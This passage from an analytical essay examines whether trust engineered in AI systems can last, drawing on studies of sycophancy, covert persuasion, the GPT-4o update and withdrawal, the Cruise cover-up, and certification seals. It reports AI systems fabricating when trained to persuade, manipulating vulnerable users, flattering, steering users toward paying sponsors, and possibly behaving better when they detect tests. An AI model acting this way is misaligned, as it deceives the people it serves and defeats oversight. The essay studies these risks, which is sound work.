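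All of these cues can also raise trust in a system that deserves it. Some people who ask whether they behaved badly did nothing wrong, and a chatbot that tells them so is right. A friendly voice might persuade the pensioner who distrusts a useful assistant to try it and claim the benefit she is owed. Engineered trust would leave her better off, even though the voice gave her no evidence of the assistant's quality. But the same voice would be equally effective at persuading her to trust a bad assistant.

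Honest systems may not have to be less persuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training models only to change a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. It also found that combining better starting models, explicit guidance on strategy and a reward that also accounted for alignment improved both the models' behaviour and their ability to persuade.

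It is less clear whether users would trust a chatbot that firmly corrects them. Naveed and Fain instructed their accurate version to be respectful, but participants rated it the least respectful of the four. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it. If the wording was the problem, a developer could recover the lost trust by making the chatbot more tactful. If people simply dislike hearing that they are wrong, an honest chatbot will be at a disadvantage as long as users can choose a more agreeable one.

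## The argument that trust without alignment cannot last

Most experiments in which flattery or warmth raised people's trust lasted a single session, and a swindler can also do well for an afternoon. An optimist may accept their results but doubt that the trust survives years of use. The optimist's argument runs as follows:

1. A misaligned system eventually harms the people who use it.
2. They notice the harm.
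3. They blame the system for it.
4. They can leave.
5. Therefore engineered trust in a misaligned system collapses.

The argument works well for a restaurant that serves bad oysters. The diner is ill by midnight, blames the oysters and eats elsewhere from then on. With an AI system, noticing the harm, tracing it to the system and switching to an alternative can each take much longer or fail altogether.

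### How long discovery takes

Suppose each use of a system harms the user with probability q, and the user notices the harm and traces it to the system with probability d. Each use therefore leads to discovery with probability qd, so discovery takes 1/(qd) uses on average, just as getting a six takes an average of six throws of a die. In the table, q is 0.01, meaning that one use in a hundred does harm.

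| Chance of noticing and blaming (d) | Average uses until discovery | Average harms by then | Time at five uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 2 | 40 days |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 days |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 5½ years |

The number of harms before discovery is 1/d, so it doesn't depend on how often the system does harm. If harm were ten times rarer, discovery would take ten times as long, but the user in the bottom row would still suffer 100 harms first.

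A company that profits from the harm therefore has more reason to care about d than about q. Suppose the travel assistant that favours paying hotels earns its maker $5 for each booking it steers to a worse hotel, and the maker loses $200 of future profit when a customer finds out and leaves. Steering a booking brings in $5 and costs $200 times d on average, so it is profitable whenever d is below 2.5%, even if customers eventually find out.

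An average d can also mislead. If half of a system's users have a d of 0.5 and the other half 0.01, the average d is 0.255, which suggests discovery after about 390 uses. But the average wait across these users is 5,100 uses, because the less perceptive half take so long. Williams and Carroll's simulations, in which models learned to manipulate only the most vulnerable users, suggest that training could concentrate harm on that half.

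The model treats d as fixed, although it probably changes with trust. A suspicious user checks more and finds more. On Nguyen's account, a trusting user has stopped asking questions, so engineered trust makes users less likely to discover that it was engineered.

However, the model considers each user alone, and users can talk to each other. If a million people each used the system in the bottom row five times a day, together they would make about 500 discoveries a day. If they compared notes, and others believed them, the public could learn within a week what a typical user would need years to find out.

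### Whether people notice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to stop following bad advice. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

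In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Students switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. Students learned from the model's record, but most of those who had only seen it be wrong still followed it.

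Later experiments showed that this learning depended on people being told the correct answers. In the paper's summary figures, people who got this feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. People also tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. Conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute, so months of use might teach people more, but only if they find out when the advice was wrong.

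Often it doesn't. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial or career advice can arrive years late, and that questions about history, politics or relationships may never get a definite answer. Economists call a service a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even afterwards. A driver whose car runs well after a repair can't tell whether it needed the new part. Similarly, someone who loses a friend after following a chatbot's advice not to apologise will never know whether an apology would have saved the friendship. For advice like this, d may be close to zero.

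The best reply is that other people can judge what the user can't. A consumer magazine can take a car with nothing wrong with it to twenty garages and count how many recommend a repair. Researchers can describe thousands of quarrels to chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues found this way that chatbots side with people whom others judge to be in the wrong. Users can then read the results instead of having to discover the problem themselves.

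But this works only if testers see the same behaviour as users. Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, and an AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use could also behave better during tests and gain trust from the results. Testers can respond by disguising tests as ordinary requests and by inspecting records of real use. Inspection is harder to evade, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation, and users may not want strangers to read their conversations.

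### Whether hidden harm is worth much

A system that hides its misbehaviour well may also achieve little by misbehaving. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot with web search and the other features of a commercial assistant. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly altered it for some participants. For the next eight weeks, the altered chatbot argued against the participant's own opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

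Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36. Opportunities for covert persuasion were scarce, since after five weeks only a third of participants in the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, the share reached only 60%. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash.

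This is somewhat reassuring for the optimist, at least about political persuasion. Raising an unrelated subject attracts attention, so a chatbot can't do it often. But the travel assistant's user has asked for a hotel and expects a recommendation, so one sentence can cost that user $80 without sounding out of place.

### Error, bad luck or motive

It is easier to notice that an adviser is wrong than to know why. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students whose adviser had been wrong in all four opening conversations rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7. They then rated the explanation that it had made mistakes at 5.7 and the explanation that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9, although only the second was true.

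This may not matter to the optimist's argument, since people can abandon an adviser that is always wrong without knowing the reason. It matters more when the system is usually right. A user who thinks a bad hotel recommendation was a mistake might trust the assistant with the next booking, especially after an update that is supposed to improve results. If the user knew about the hotel's payments, they would have reason to doubt every recommendation.

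Bad luck makes it even harder to tell whether the assistant is to blame. Suppose 5% of bookings made by an honest assistant disappoint people, and a dishonest assistant raises this to 6%. A user who recorded every trip and knew the honest rate exactly would need about 3,000 bookings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No traveller will make that many. A booking website could compare that many trips in an afternoon, but the company that runs it may be the one taking the hotels' money.

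### Whether people can leave

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by going elsewhere, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Engineered trust is most fragile when exit is easy. But an AI assistant that knows its user's preferences, contacts and half-finished projects is harder to replace than a restaurant, and an employee may have to use whichever assistant the employer has bought.

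A developer can make it easier or harder for users to leave. Velez and colleagues wanted people to switch to their chatbot, so they asked those who already used AI to have their current assistant write a "handoff document" describing their preferences. If every assistant would write a good one when asked, users could switch much more easily.

The optimist can also say that dependence keeps people using an assistant but doesn't preserve their trust. Someone who stays with an assistant they dislike because moving would take a week no longer trusts it, so the engineered trust has collapsed even though the company still gets paid. This is a fair reply, but if the company can keep its customers after losing their trust, the threat of collapse gives it less reason to behave well. Dependent users may also prefer not to find fault, since admitting that an assistant is bad would oblige them to do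 something about it.

### Other people's losses, and very large ones

The argument assumes that the harm falls on users. But the owner of the holiday flat whose agent invents rival bidders profits at the guests' expense. Such an agent could earn more trust from its owner by treating other people worse.

The optimist can count on guests to complain, leave bad reviews or take the owner to court, so that harming them also hurts the owner. This works best when victims know they have been harmed and can find whoever is responsible. It works badly when thousands of people lose a few dollars each, as guests who rush into a booking probably would.

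People can also learn from a failure only if they can recover from it. An investor who loses 1% of their savings to bad advice can find a better adviser, but one who loses everything learns too late to benefit. If a system that controls a power grid failed badly enough, its users might not get the chance to choose another. The model is misleading here because it counts uses and not the harm from each use, so two systems with the same q and d can do very different amounts of damage before anyone finds out.

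People can learn from small failures, which often precede large ones, and from other people's disasters, as airlines do after a crash. But an AI system may work well on every small task and fail only when it gets a task large enough to make failing worthwhile. Even if the optimist is right that trust would then collapse, that is no reason to risk the disaster.

### Studies over time

Few studies have followed the same users long enough to show whether misplaced trust lasts. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that most research on trust in language models uses set tasks or controlled experiments, so researchers know little about how people adjust their trust after errors in everyday use.

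Existing studies show no quick collapse in trust. In the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' experiment, before the chatbot argued against anyone, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The participants were paid to use it, and nobody had yet given them a reason to distrust it, so this shows only that trust can grow with ordinary use. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by their chatbots, including the sycophantic one.

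*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about their use of AI. Their ethical judgements became more discriminating, and most distinguished between using AI for professional work and using it in exams. But they may have moved towards relying on it too much for complex technical tasks, trusting its abilities beyond what they could check. This fits Jones and colleagues' results, because people get the least feedback on complex tasks.

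In the Melbourne surveys, trust in AI at work fell while use rose, which fits the optimist's view better. But the surveys covered AI in general, so they can't show that trust fell most in the least trustworthy systems.

### GPT-4o: a flattering update and a protest

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

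Before the release, some expert testers on OpenAI's staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model scored well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

The update lasted about three days after it reached everyone. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew it after widespread complaints that the model was too agreeable and even supported delusions. OpenAI was also monitoring the release and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

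The episode is good evidence that users can expose a misaligned system when there are enough of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, many of whom could post their strangest conversations publicly. But the change was sudden and extreme. Few participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seem to have noticed that GPT-4o was taking their side, and a model that became slightly more flattering each month might never cause a scandal.

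OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy relies on the optimist's second premise, because it will reduce flattery only if people who keep using a flattering chatbot come to like it less.

Users showed no sign of leaving ChatGPT en masse either. Jones and colleagues cite a later figure of more than 700 million weekly users. OpenAI had removed the behaviour before most people had a reason to leave, so the episode is a better example of misalignment being discovered than of trust collapsing.

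Users objected much more strongly when OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 for most people, and within hours thousands were protesting online. OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One creative professional called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

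The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. They also don't show that people were defending a model that harmed them. The April version of GPT-4o had been gone for three months, so people were asking for a different version, and some had sound practical reasons for preferring it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do, but Lai's evidence about work suggests it was a mix of the two.

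Still, the protest exposes a weakness in the optimist's argument, which assumes that users will want to leave a bad system. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If such a model were seriously misaligned, its own users might fight hardest to keep it.

The protesters were attached to GPT-4o but not to OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of about 57,000 posts, found slightly more posts about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company than about experiences with the model. OpenAI's attempt to replace GPT-4o helped separate trust in the model from trust in the company.

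OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could mean several hundred thousand people. It also said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped the personalities of newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt before the retirement, partly over the replacement's comparatively cold personality, but this time OpenAI did not give way.

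### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The failure to detect her was a failure of competence, but Cruise's response gave people a reason to doubt its motives. GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state's utilities regulator. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Company leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and they showed journalists a video that stopped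 before the Cruise car hit the woman.

Cruise also met several public agencies that day. Its staff planned to play the full video without explaining it, and they didn't mention the dragging to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or the federal road-safety regulator. Internet problems probably kept both agencies from seeing the whole video clearly. Two employees told the investigators that a colleague had expressed relief after the DMV meeting, and one of them recalled the words "we dodged a bullet".

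The California DMV (2023) disputes that Cruise showed it the full video. It says in its suspension order that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement only from another government agency. Cruise had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments the same day, and because agencies talk to each other, the DMV was likely to hear about it eventually.

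On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test cars without a driver. Its legal grounds included unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). The chief executive and other senior managers resigned (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024).

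Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, cautioned that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving the federal regulator a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise left the dragging out of its written report and did not correct the omission in a later one, although it had sent the regulator the full video on the first day.

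Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay the utilities regulator $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. These were small sums for a company this size. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm because it stopped the business.

GM ended its funding for the taxi service in December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and did not mention the crash. It expected the restructuring of Cruise to save more than $1 billion a year, so it might have closed Cruise even if the company had been honest. But Cruise had lost much of a year while its rivals developed their services, and that delay probably contributed to the decision.

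### Who ended the trust

In neither case did engineered trust collapse because users found out one by one and left.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o, from August 2025 | Cruise, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who objected** | Users and outside experts | Users, to the withdrawal | Regulators |
| **Who acted** | OpenAI | OpenAI | The DMV, then Cruise, then GM |
| **How long it took** | About 3 days | Days to restore it, 6 months to retire it | 22 days to the suspension, 14 months to the end of funding |
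| **What users did** | Complained, but mostly stayed | Protested to keep the model | Lost the service |

Users did play a part in the first case. They could see the evidence on their own screens and compare it with what others had received. OpenAI could also reverse the update easily, and it had a commercial reason to do so before more people lost confidence.

Cruise's passengers could hardly have done the same. The company said this was the first time in over five million miles of driving that one of its cars had been involved in injuring a pedestrian. At that rate, someone who rode five miles every day would go more than 2,700 years on average before being in the car during such an incident. Even a passenger who was there might not have known what the car had done, or what the company later told the DMV. The trust ended because a regulator could demand the video and take the cars off the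 road.

The travel assistant that favours paying hotels could escape both kinds of discovery. Each traveller sees a different recommendation in a private conversation, so there is nothing obviously outrageous to share, and there is no crash to prompt an official investigation. Researchers have caught models recommending expensive sponsored flights, but only in experiments where the researchers supplied the sponsor's instructions. Someone would need to see the instructions a particular company gives its assistant, or compare thousands of its bookings, to find out whether it does this to its customers, and a company that profits from the practice has little reason to help.

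## When it is wrong to cultivate trust

A company can profit for years from trust it has engineered, but engineering trust is not always wrong. A hospital that publishes accurate test results for its AI software raises trust without becoming more trustworthy, just as a swindler with a warm voice does, but the hospital's conduct is not objectionable.

### Baier's test

According to the test Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. Her main example is a husband who entrusts the care of his children to his wife. If he relies on her fear of his anger to keep her dutiful, she has reason to look for a way out of his power once she realises it. If she relies on his gullibility to hide what she does, finding out will help to make him less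 gullible. Love, concern for a common good and professional pride usually survive such knowledge, and may grow stronger.

The travel assistant that favours hotels in return for payment fails the test, because its maker relies on travellers not knowing about the payments. It fails even if no traveller ever finds out, since the test concerns what would happen if they did. The moral objection therefore applies even when discovery is too unlikely to deter the company.

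Passing the test doesn't require telling people everything. Baier accepts that citizens can trust intelligence officers without knowing what the officers know. Similarly, a welfare office might keep the exact rules of its fraud-detection software secret if honest claimants would accept this once they understood why. It would be hard to justify hiding that software was rejecting their claims. It is also sometimes acceptable for trust to depend on fear of punishment. People trust strangers not to rob them partly because the law deters robbers, and users may rely on a company's fear of fines in the same way.

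Baier calls the test tentative and lists several weaknesses. The test assumes that people mind being exploited, and if they don't, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass. It also considers only two parties at a time, whereas an AI assistant involves at least a user, a developer and whoever pays for its recommendations. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) proposes treating trust in AI as trust in all the relationships the system mediates, including those with developers and lawmakers. Including all these relationships makes the test more realistic but much harder to apply.

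Finally, Baier worries that inspecting healthy trust can destroy it, so she suggests that it may be wiser to use the test only where some distrust already exists. AI companies easily meet that condition because some people already distrust them.

### Better-placed trust

The right aim is to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which means judging whether they are competent, honest and reliable at the task in question. Governments and companies often speak as if more trust were always better, but O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls increasing trust "a stupid aim". People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. A government that set out to raise the share of citizens who trust AI could meet its target while people chose the worst products.

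In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that trust benefits those who give it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can be valuable to people "in the business of duping others". An organisation can't rebuild trust by itself, because other people have to give it. It can only deserve trust and offer those people evidence they can use.

O'Neill's example of such evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which suggests that it is confident in its socks. A guarantee like this is good evidence only if customers can tell when to claim on it, as they can when a sock has a hole. The maker of the travel assistant could safely promise a refund to every customer who proved that it had steered them to a worse hotel, because hardly any of them could prove it.

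O'Neill's aim also covers failures that Baier's test misses. Suppose a small company's staff sincerely believe in their symptom checker and hide nothing about it, but it often misses meningitis. Nobody relies on anyone's ignorance or fear, yet patients who trust the checker have misplaced their trust.

### What is wrong with manipulation

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that lead people to endorse their new beliefs for themselves. Much ordinary influence fits neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys attempts to explain more exactly what makes manipulation wrong.

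One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, as a subliminal advertisement would if it worked. But defining manipulation as hidden influence would exclude nagging and guilt trips, which their targets almost always notice. It would be too broad to define it as any influence that doesn't work through reasons, because that would include dressing up for a job interview.

Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Others describe it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a companion chatbot sending sulky messages whenever its user wants to log off. Michael Klenk argues that the fault is carelessness, because manipulators want a result and disregard whether their method shows the other person any reason for it.

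Klenk's account suits AI particularly well because it doesn't require an intent to mislead. Training a chatbot on users' approval can make it flatter them even if nobody planned that. A developer is careless in Klenk's sense if they check whether a new version raises trust scores but never whether it gives users better grounds for trust.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that different definitions of manipulation lead to different design rules. If manipulation is hidden influence, a notice saying "we chose this voice because people trust it" might be enough. If it is trickery, the notice fails whenever people still end up with a false belief. If it is carelessness, the developer has to find out which features help people judge the system and which only make them like it.

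Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. It often harms people, but most philosophers think it can be wrong even when it benefits them. Many say it undermines autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. Claudia Mills similarly argues that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. Her description fits a company that tests twenty voices and keeps whichever sells the most upgrades.

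Sarah Buss objects that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices, and that romance would be difficult without some manipulation. But two people on a date each know that the other is trying to impress them, while someone asking a chatbot about a pension has no warning that its answers may be manipulative.

### The case for winning people over

Almost nobody can inspect an AI model, so people have to use shortcuts to judge it, and those who lack good cues will fall back on poor ones. This supports raising trust in AI only through cues that depend on its quality. A doctor's registration, for example, is a better cue than a white coat that anyone can buy, because a regulator can take the registration away.

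A developer has to give an interface some tone, but doesn't have to choose the one that makes people least careful with their money. Even a cold voice isn't neutral, since it may make people distrust a good system. Defenders of "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented, similarly argue that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate first, so it may seem harmless to pick the order that favours the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still may not shove a rival candidate out of the door.

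The third reply is that distrust can cost lives, and breast cancer screening shows how.

### What a hospital may tell its patients

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

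Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These figures and the rate of missed cancers imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

A woman who avoids screening because of the AI therefore gives up much more than the AI adds. If more than a fifth of women stayed away for that reason, and their risk was average, screening with AI would find fewer cancers than the old method did. The radiologist Basak Dogan warns in Applied Radiation Oncology's *A small percentage of Women Trust AI Alone to Interpret Mammograms* that scepticism about AI could affect whether women attend.

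Dogan and colleagues surveyed 518 women in 2023, and about 71% were comfortable with AI as a second reader. According to Hoodline's *Dallas women give AI mammograms a maybe* (2026), only 6.6% were comfortable with AI as the sole reader, and 84% wanted a radiologist to review anything it flagged. Since radiologists read every scan in the Swedish trial, a hospital that copied its method could meet the main demand by describing it accurately. But accurate sentences can still mislead:

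| What the hospital might say | What supports it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "A radiologist reads every mammogram." | This was so in the trial. | Some scans had one reader where they used to have two. |
| "AI helps us find more cancers." | Detection rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. | Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the result doesn't show that fewer women died. |
| "Women screened with AI had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed later." | The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. | The difference could easily be chance. |

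The last claim has already appeared in a stronger form. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The trial's margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues showed that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that it was better.

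Women worry about more than accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies* describes a Norwegian survey in which the most common main worry was the loss of human contact (30.2%), ahead of missed cancers (25.4%). A hospital could respond by putting a radiologist's name and a number to call on each letter. This would do more than engineer trust, because it would improve the service itself.

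AuntMinnie's *More women welcome AI assistance for mammography exams* quotes a researcher who advises clinics to emphasise both transparency and reassurance. Usually they can do both, but when a fact is likely to worry patients, a hospital has to choose, and by Baier's test it should choose transparency. In Dogan's survey, about 74% of women thought that hospitals should tell them about the AI or ask for their consent. A hospital that kept quiet would therefore be relying on patients not knowing something that most of them think they should be told.

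### A voice, a statement, a compliment and a chosen style

Whether an AI assistant's friendly voice passes Baier's test can depend on why the developer chose it. The developer may have wanted a voice that is pleasant to listen to, or may have found that people question a friendly assistant's recommendations less. Users who learned of the first motive would probably carry on as before, but those who learned of the second might wonder what else the company had adjusted.

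The voice also shows a gap in the test. Some influences keep working after people know about them, as flattering advice did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with AI labels, so trust may survive disclosure only because people can't help it. A better test is whether people would accept the influence once they understood it. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models includes a rule of this kind. The document treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out.

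Whether a true but selective safety statement is acceptable depends on the reason for the omission. A leaflet can leave out the software's version number because patients don't need it. But if the hospital leaves out the change from two readers to one because mentioning it might put women off, the hospital relies on their ignorance and fails the test. The same goes for an AI company that announces that outside experts tested its model but omits that they had only two days. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to create false impressions through "selective emphasis", but its honesty rules cover Claude's assertions, not a company's advertisements.

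Flattery is the clearest example of a wrong way to cultivate trust. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their business plan is sound wants a verdict, and once they know it would have praised any plan, they have no reason to believe the praise. Flattery can persist even when a developer forbids it. Anthropic's constitution describes flattery as corrosive, but company figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026 show sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, and in 9% of all the conversations in that study of personal guidance.

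A style is much easier to defend when the user has chosen it. Users who set their assistant to "cheerful" know where the cheerfulness comes from, so they are unlikely to mistake it for affection. But they have agreed only to what they understood when they chose the setting. Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, and users who pick a cheerful tone have not agreed to more mistakes about their medication. The developer should prevent that side effect or warn them about it. The defence also does not cover a style that the system infers from users' behaviour without telling them.

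### Irrelevant cues for a good system

If a kind voice led the pensioner to trust a useful assistant and claim her benefit, her trust would be well-grounded but not justified. She would still be better off, so objecting may seem fussy.

One objection is that her trust wouldn't respond to changes in the assistant. If next year's version began to recommend expensive insurance in the same friendly voice, she would have no reason to notice the difference. Another objection is that honest developers who use such cues teach the public to rely on them, which also helps dishonest developers. Anthropic's constitution says the company wants people's trust in AI to respond to whether it is warranted, and a charming voice doesn't make trust more responsive in this way, even when the system behind it is good.

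A developer is also a poor judge of whether its own system deserves the extra trust. Almost every company believes in its product, so a rule that allowed irrelevant cues only for good systems would in practice allow them for nearly every system.

These objections are much weaker if the voice only gets the pensioner to listen. Suppose it keeps her on the line while the assistant explains which benefit she qualifies for and gives her the number of the office that can confirm it. She then has a reason, independent of the voice, to claim the benefit. Using charm to get someone to listen to the evidence seems acceptable, but not as a substitute for it.

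### Whether good results excuse it

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one common view, manipulation is always a reason against an action, but a great enough benefit can outweigh that reason. Even then, anyone who could get the same result honestly should do so.

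Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women and knows that 500 of them would refuse AI if they were told about it. At the Swedish rates, the hospital would find an average of about 3.2 cancers among the 500 if it hid the AI, and about 2.5 if it told them and offered the old double reading. It would therefore find less than one extra cancer by deceiving them, which is a weak excuse for misleading 500 people about their own medical care.

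The excuse is stronger if the hospital has no second radiologist to spare and the 500 would otherwise go unscreened. But patients may find out that the hospital hid the AI. If 2,000 women then stayed away from the next round, the hospital would miss about 13 cancers. On those numbers, hiding the AI would do more harm than good on average if the chance of exposure was above one in four. A hospital tempted to deceive its patients is likely to underestimate that chance.

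Emergencies are different, because there may be no time for an honest explanation. If a river is about to flood a town, a government may give its AI warning system the most commanding voice available, even though the voice is no evidence that the forecast is right. Most residents would probably accept this if they learned of it afterwards, so the warning would pass Baier's test as well. A government that used the same voice to persuade people to accept automated welfare decisions would not have this justification, since it would have had months to explain the decisions.

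## Evidence that could make trust follow alignment

A friendly voice is no evidence of an assistant's aims, because any developer can add one. For people to trust aligned systems and distrust the others, they need cues that a misaligned system can't easily produce. Certificates, audits and incident reports might provide such cues, but only if they usually detect misaligned systems.

### What a seal is worth

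Suppose half of all AI assistants are aligned with their users, and an organisation awards a seal to assistants that pass its checks. Without knowing whether an assistant has the seal, a buyer should be 50% confident that it is aligned. If 95% of aligned assistants and 90% of misaligned ones get the seal, then out of 200 assistants, 95 aligned and 90 misaligned ones carry it. A buyer who sees the seal should then be 95/185, or 51%, confident that the assistant is aligned. If only 20% of misaligned assistants get the seal, the buyer should be 95/115, or 83%, confident.

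This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the seal = odds before × (share of aligned systems that have it ÷ share of misaligned systems that have it)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.06 for the lax seal and 4.75 for the strict one. For a friendly voice it is close to 1, so hearing one should leave a buyer's confidence where it was. The rule also covers a missing seal and a less favourable starting point:

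| | Seal present, half of assistants aligned | Seal missing, half of assistants aligned | Seal present, a tenth of assistants aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax seal (95% and 90% obtain it) | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| Strict seal (95% and 20% obtain it) | 83% | 6% | 35% |

Nearly every assistant carries the lax seal, so buyers learn more about an assistant that lacks it than about one that has it. Even the strict seal can't make up for a market where most assistants are bad.

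The two seals may look the same on a website, and buyers seldom know how many misaligned systems get either one. Someone who mistakes the lax seal for the strict one will be 83% confident when the evidence supports only 51%. The extra 32 points are engineered trust, even if everything the certifier publishes is true. A seal can even be evidence against a company if bad companies seek it more eagerly than good ones, as they seem to have done with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

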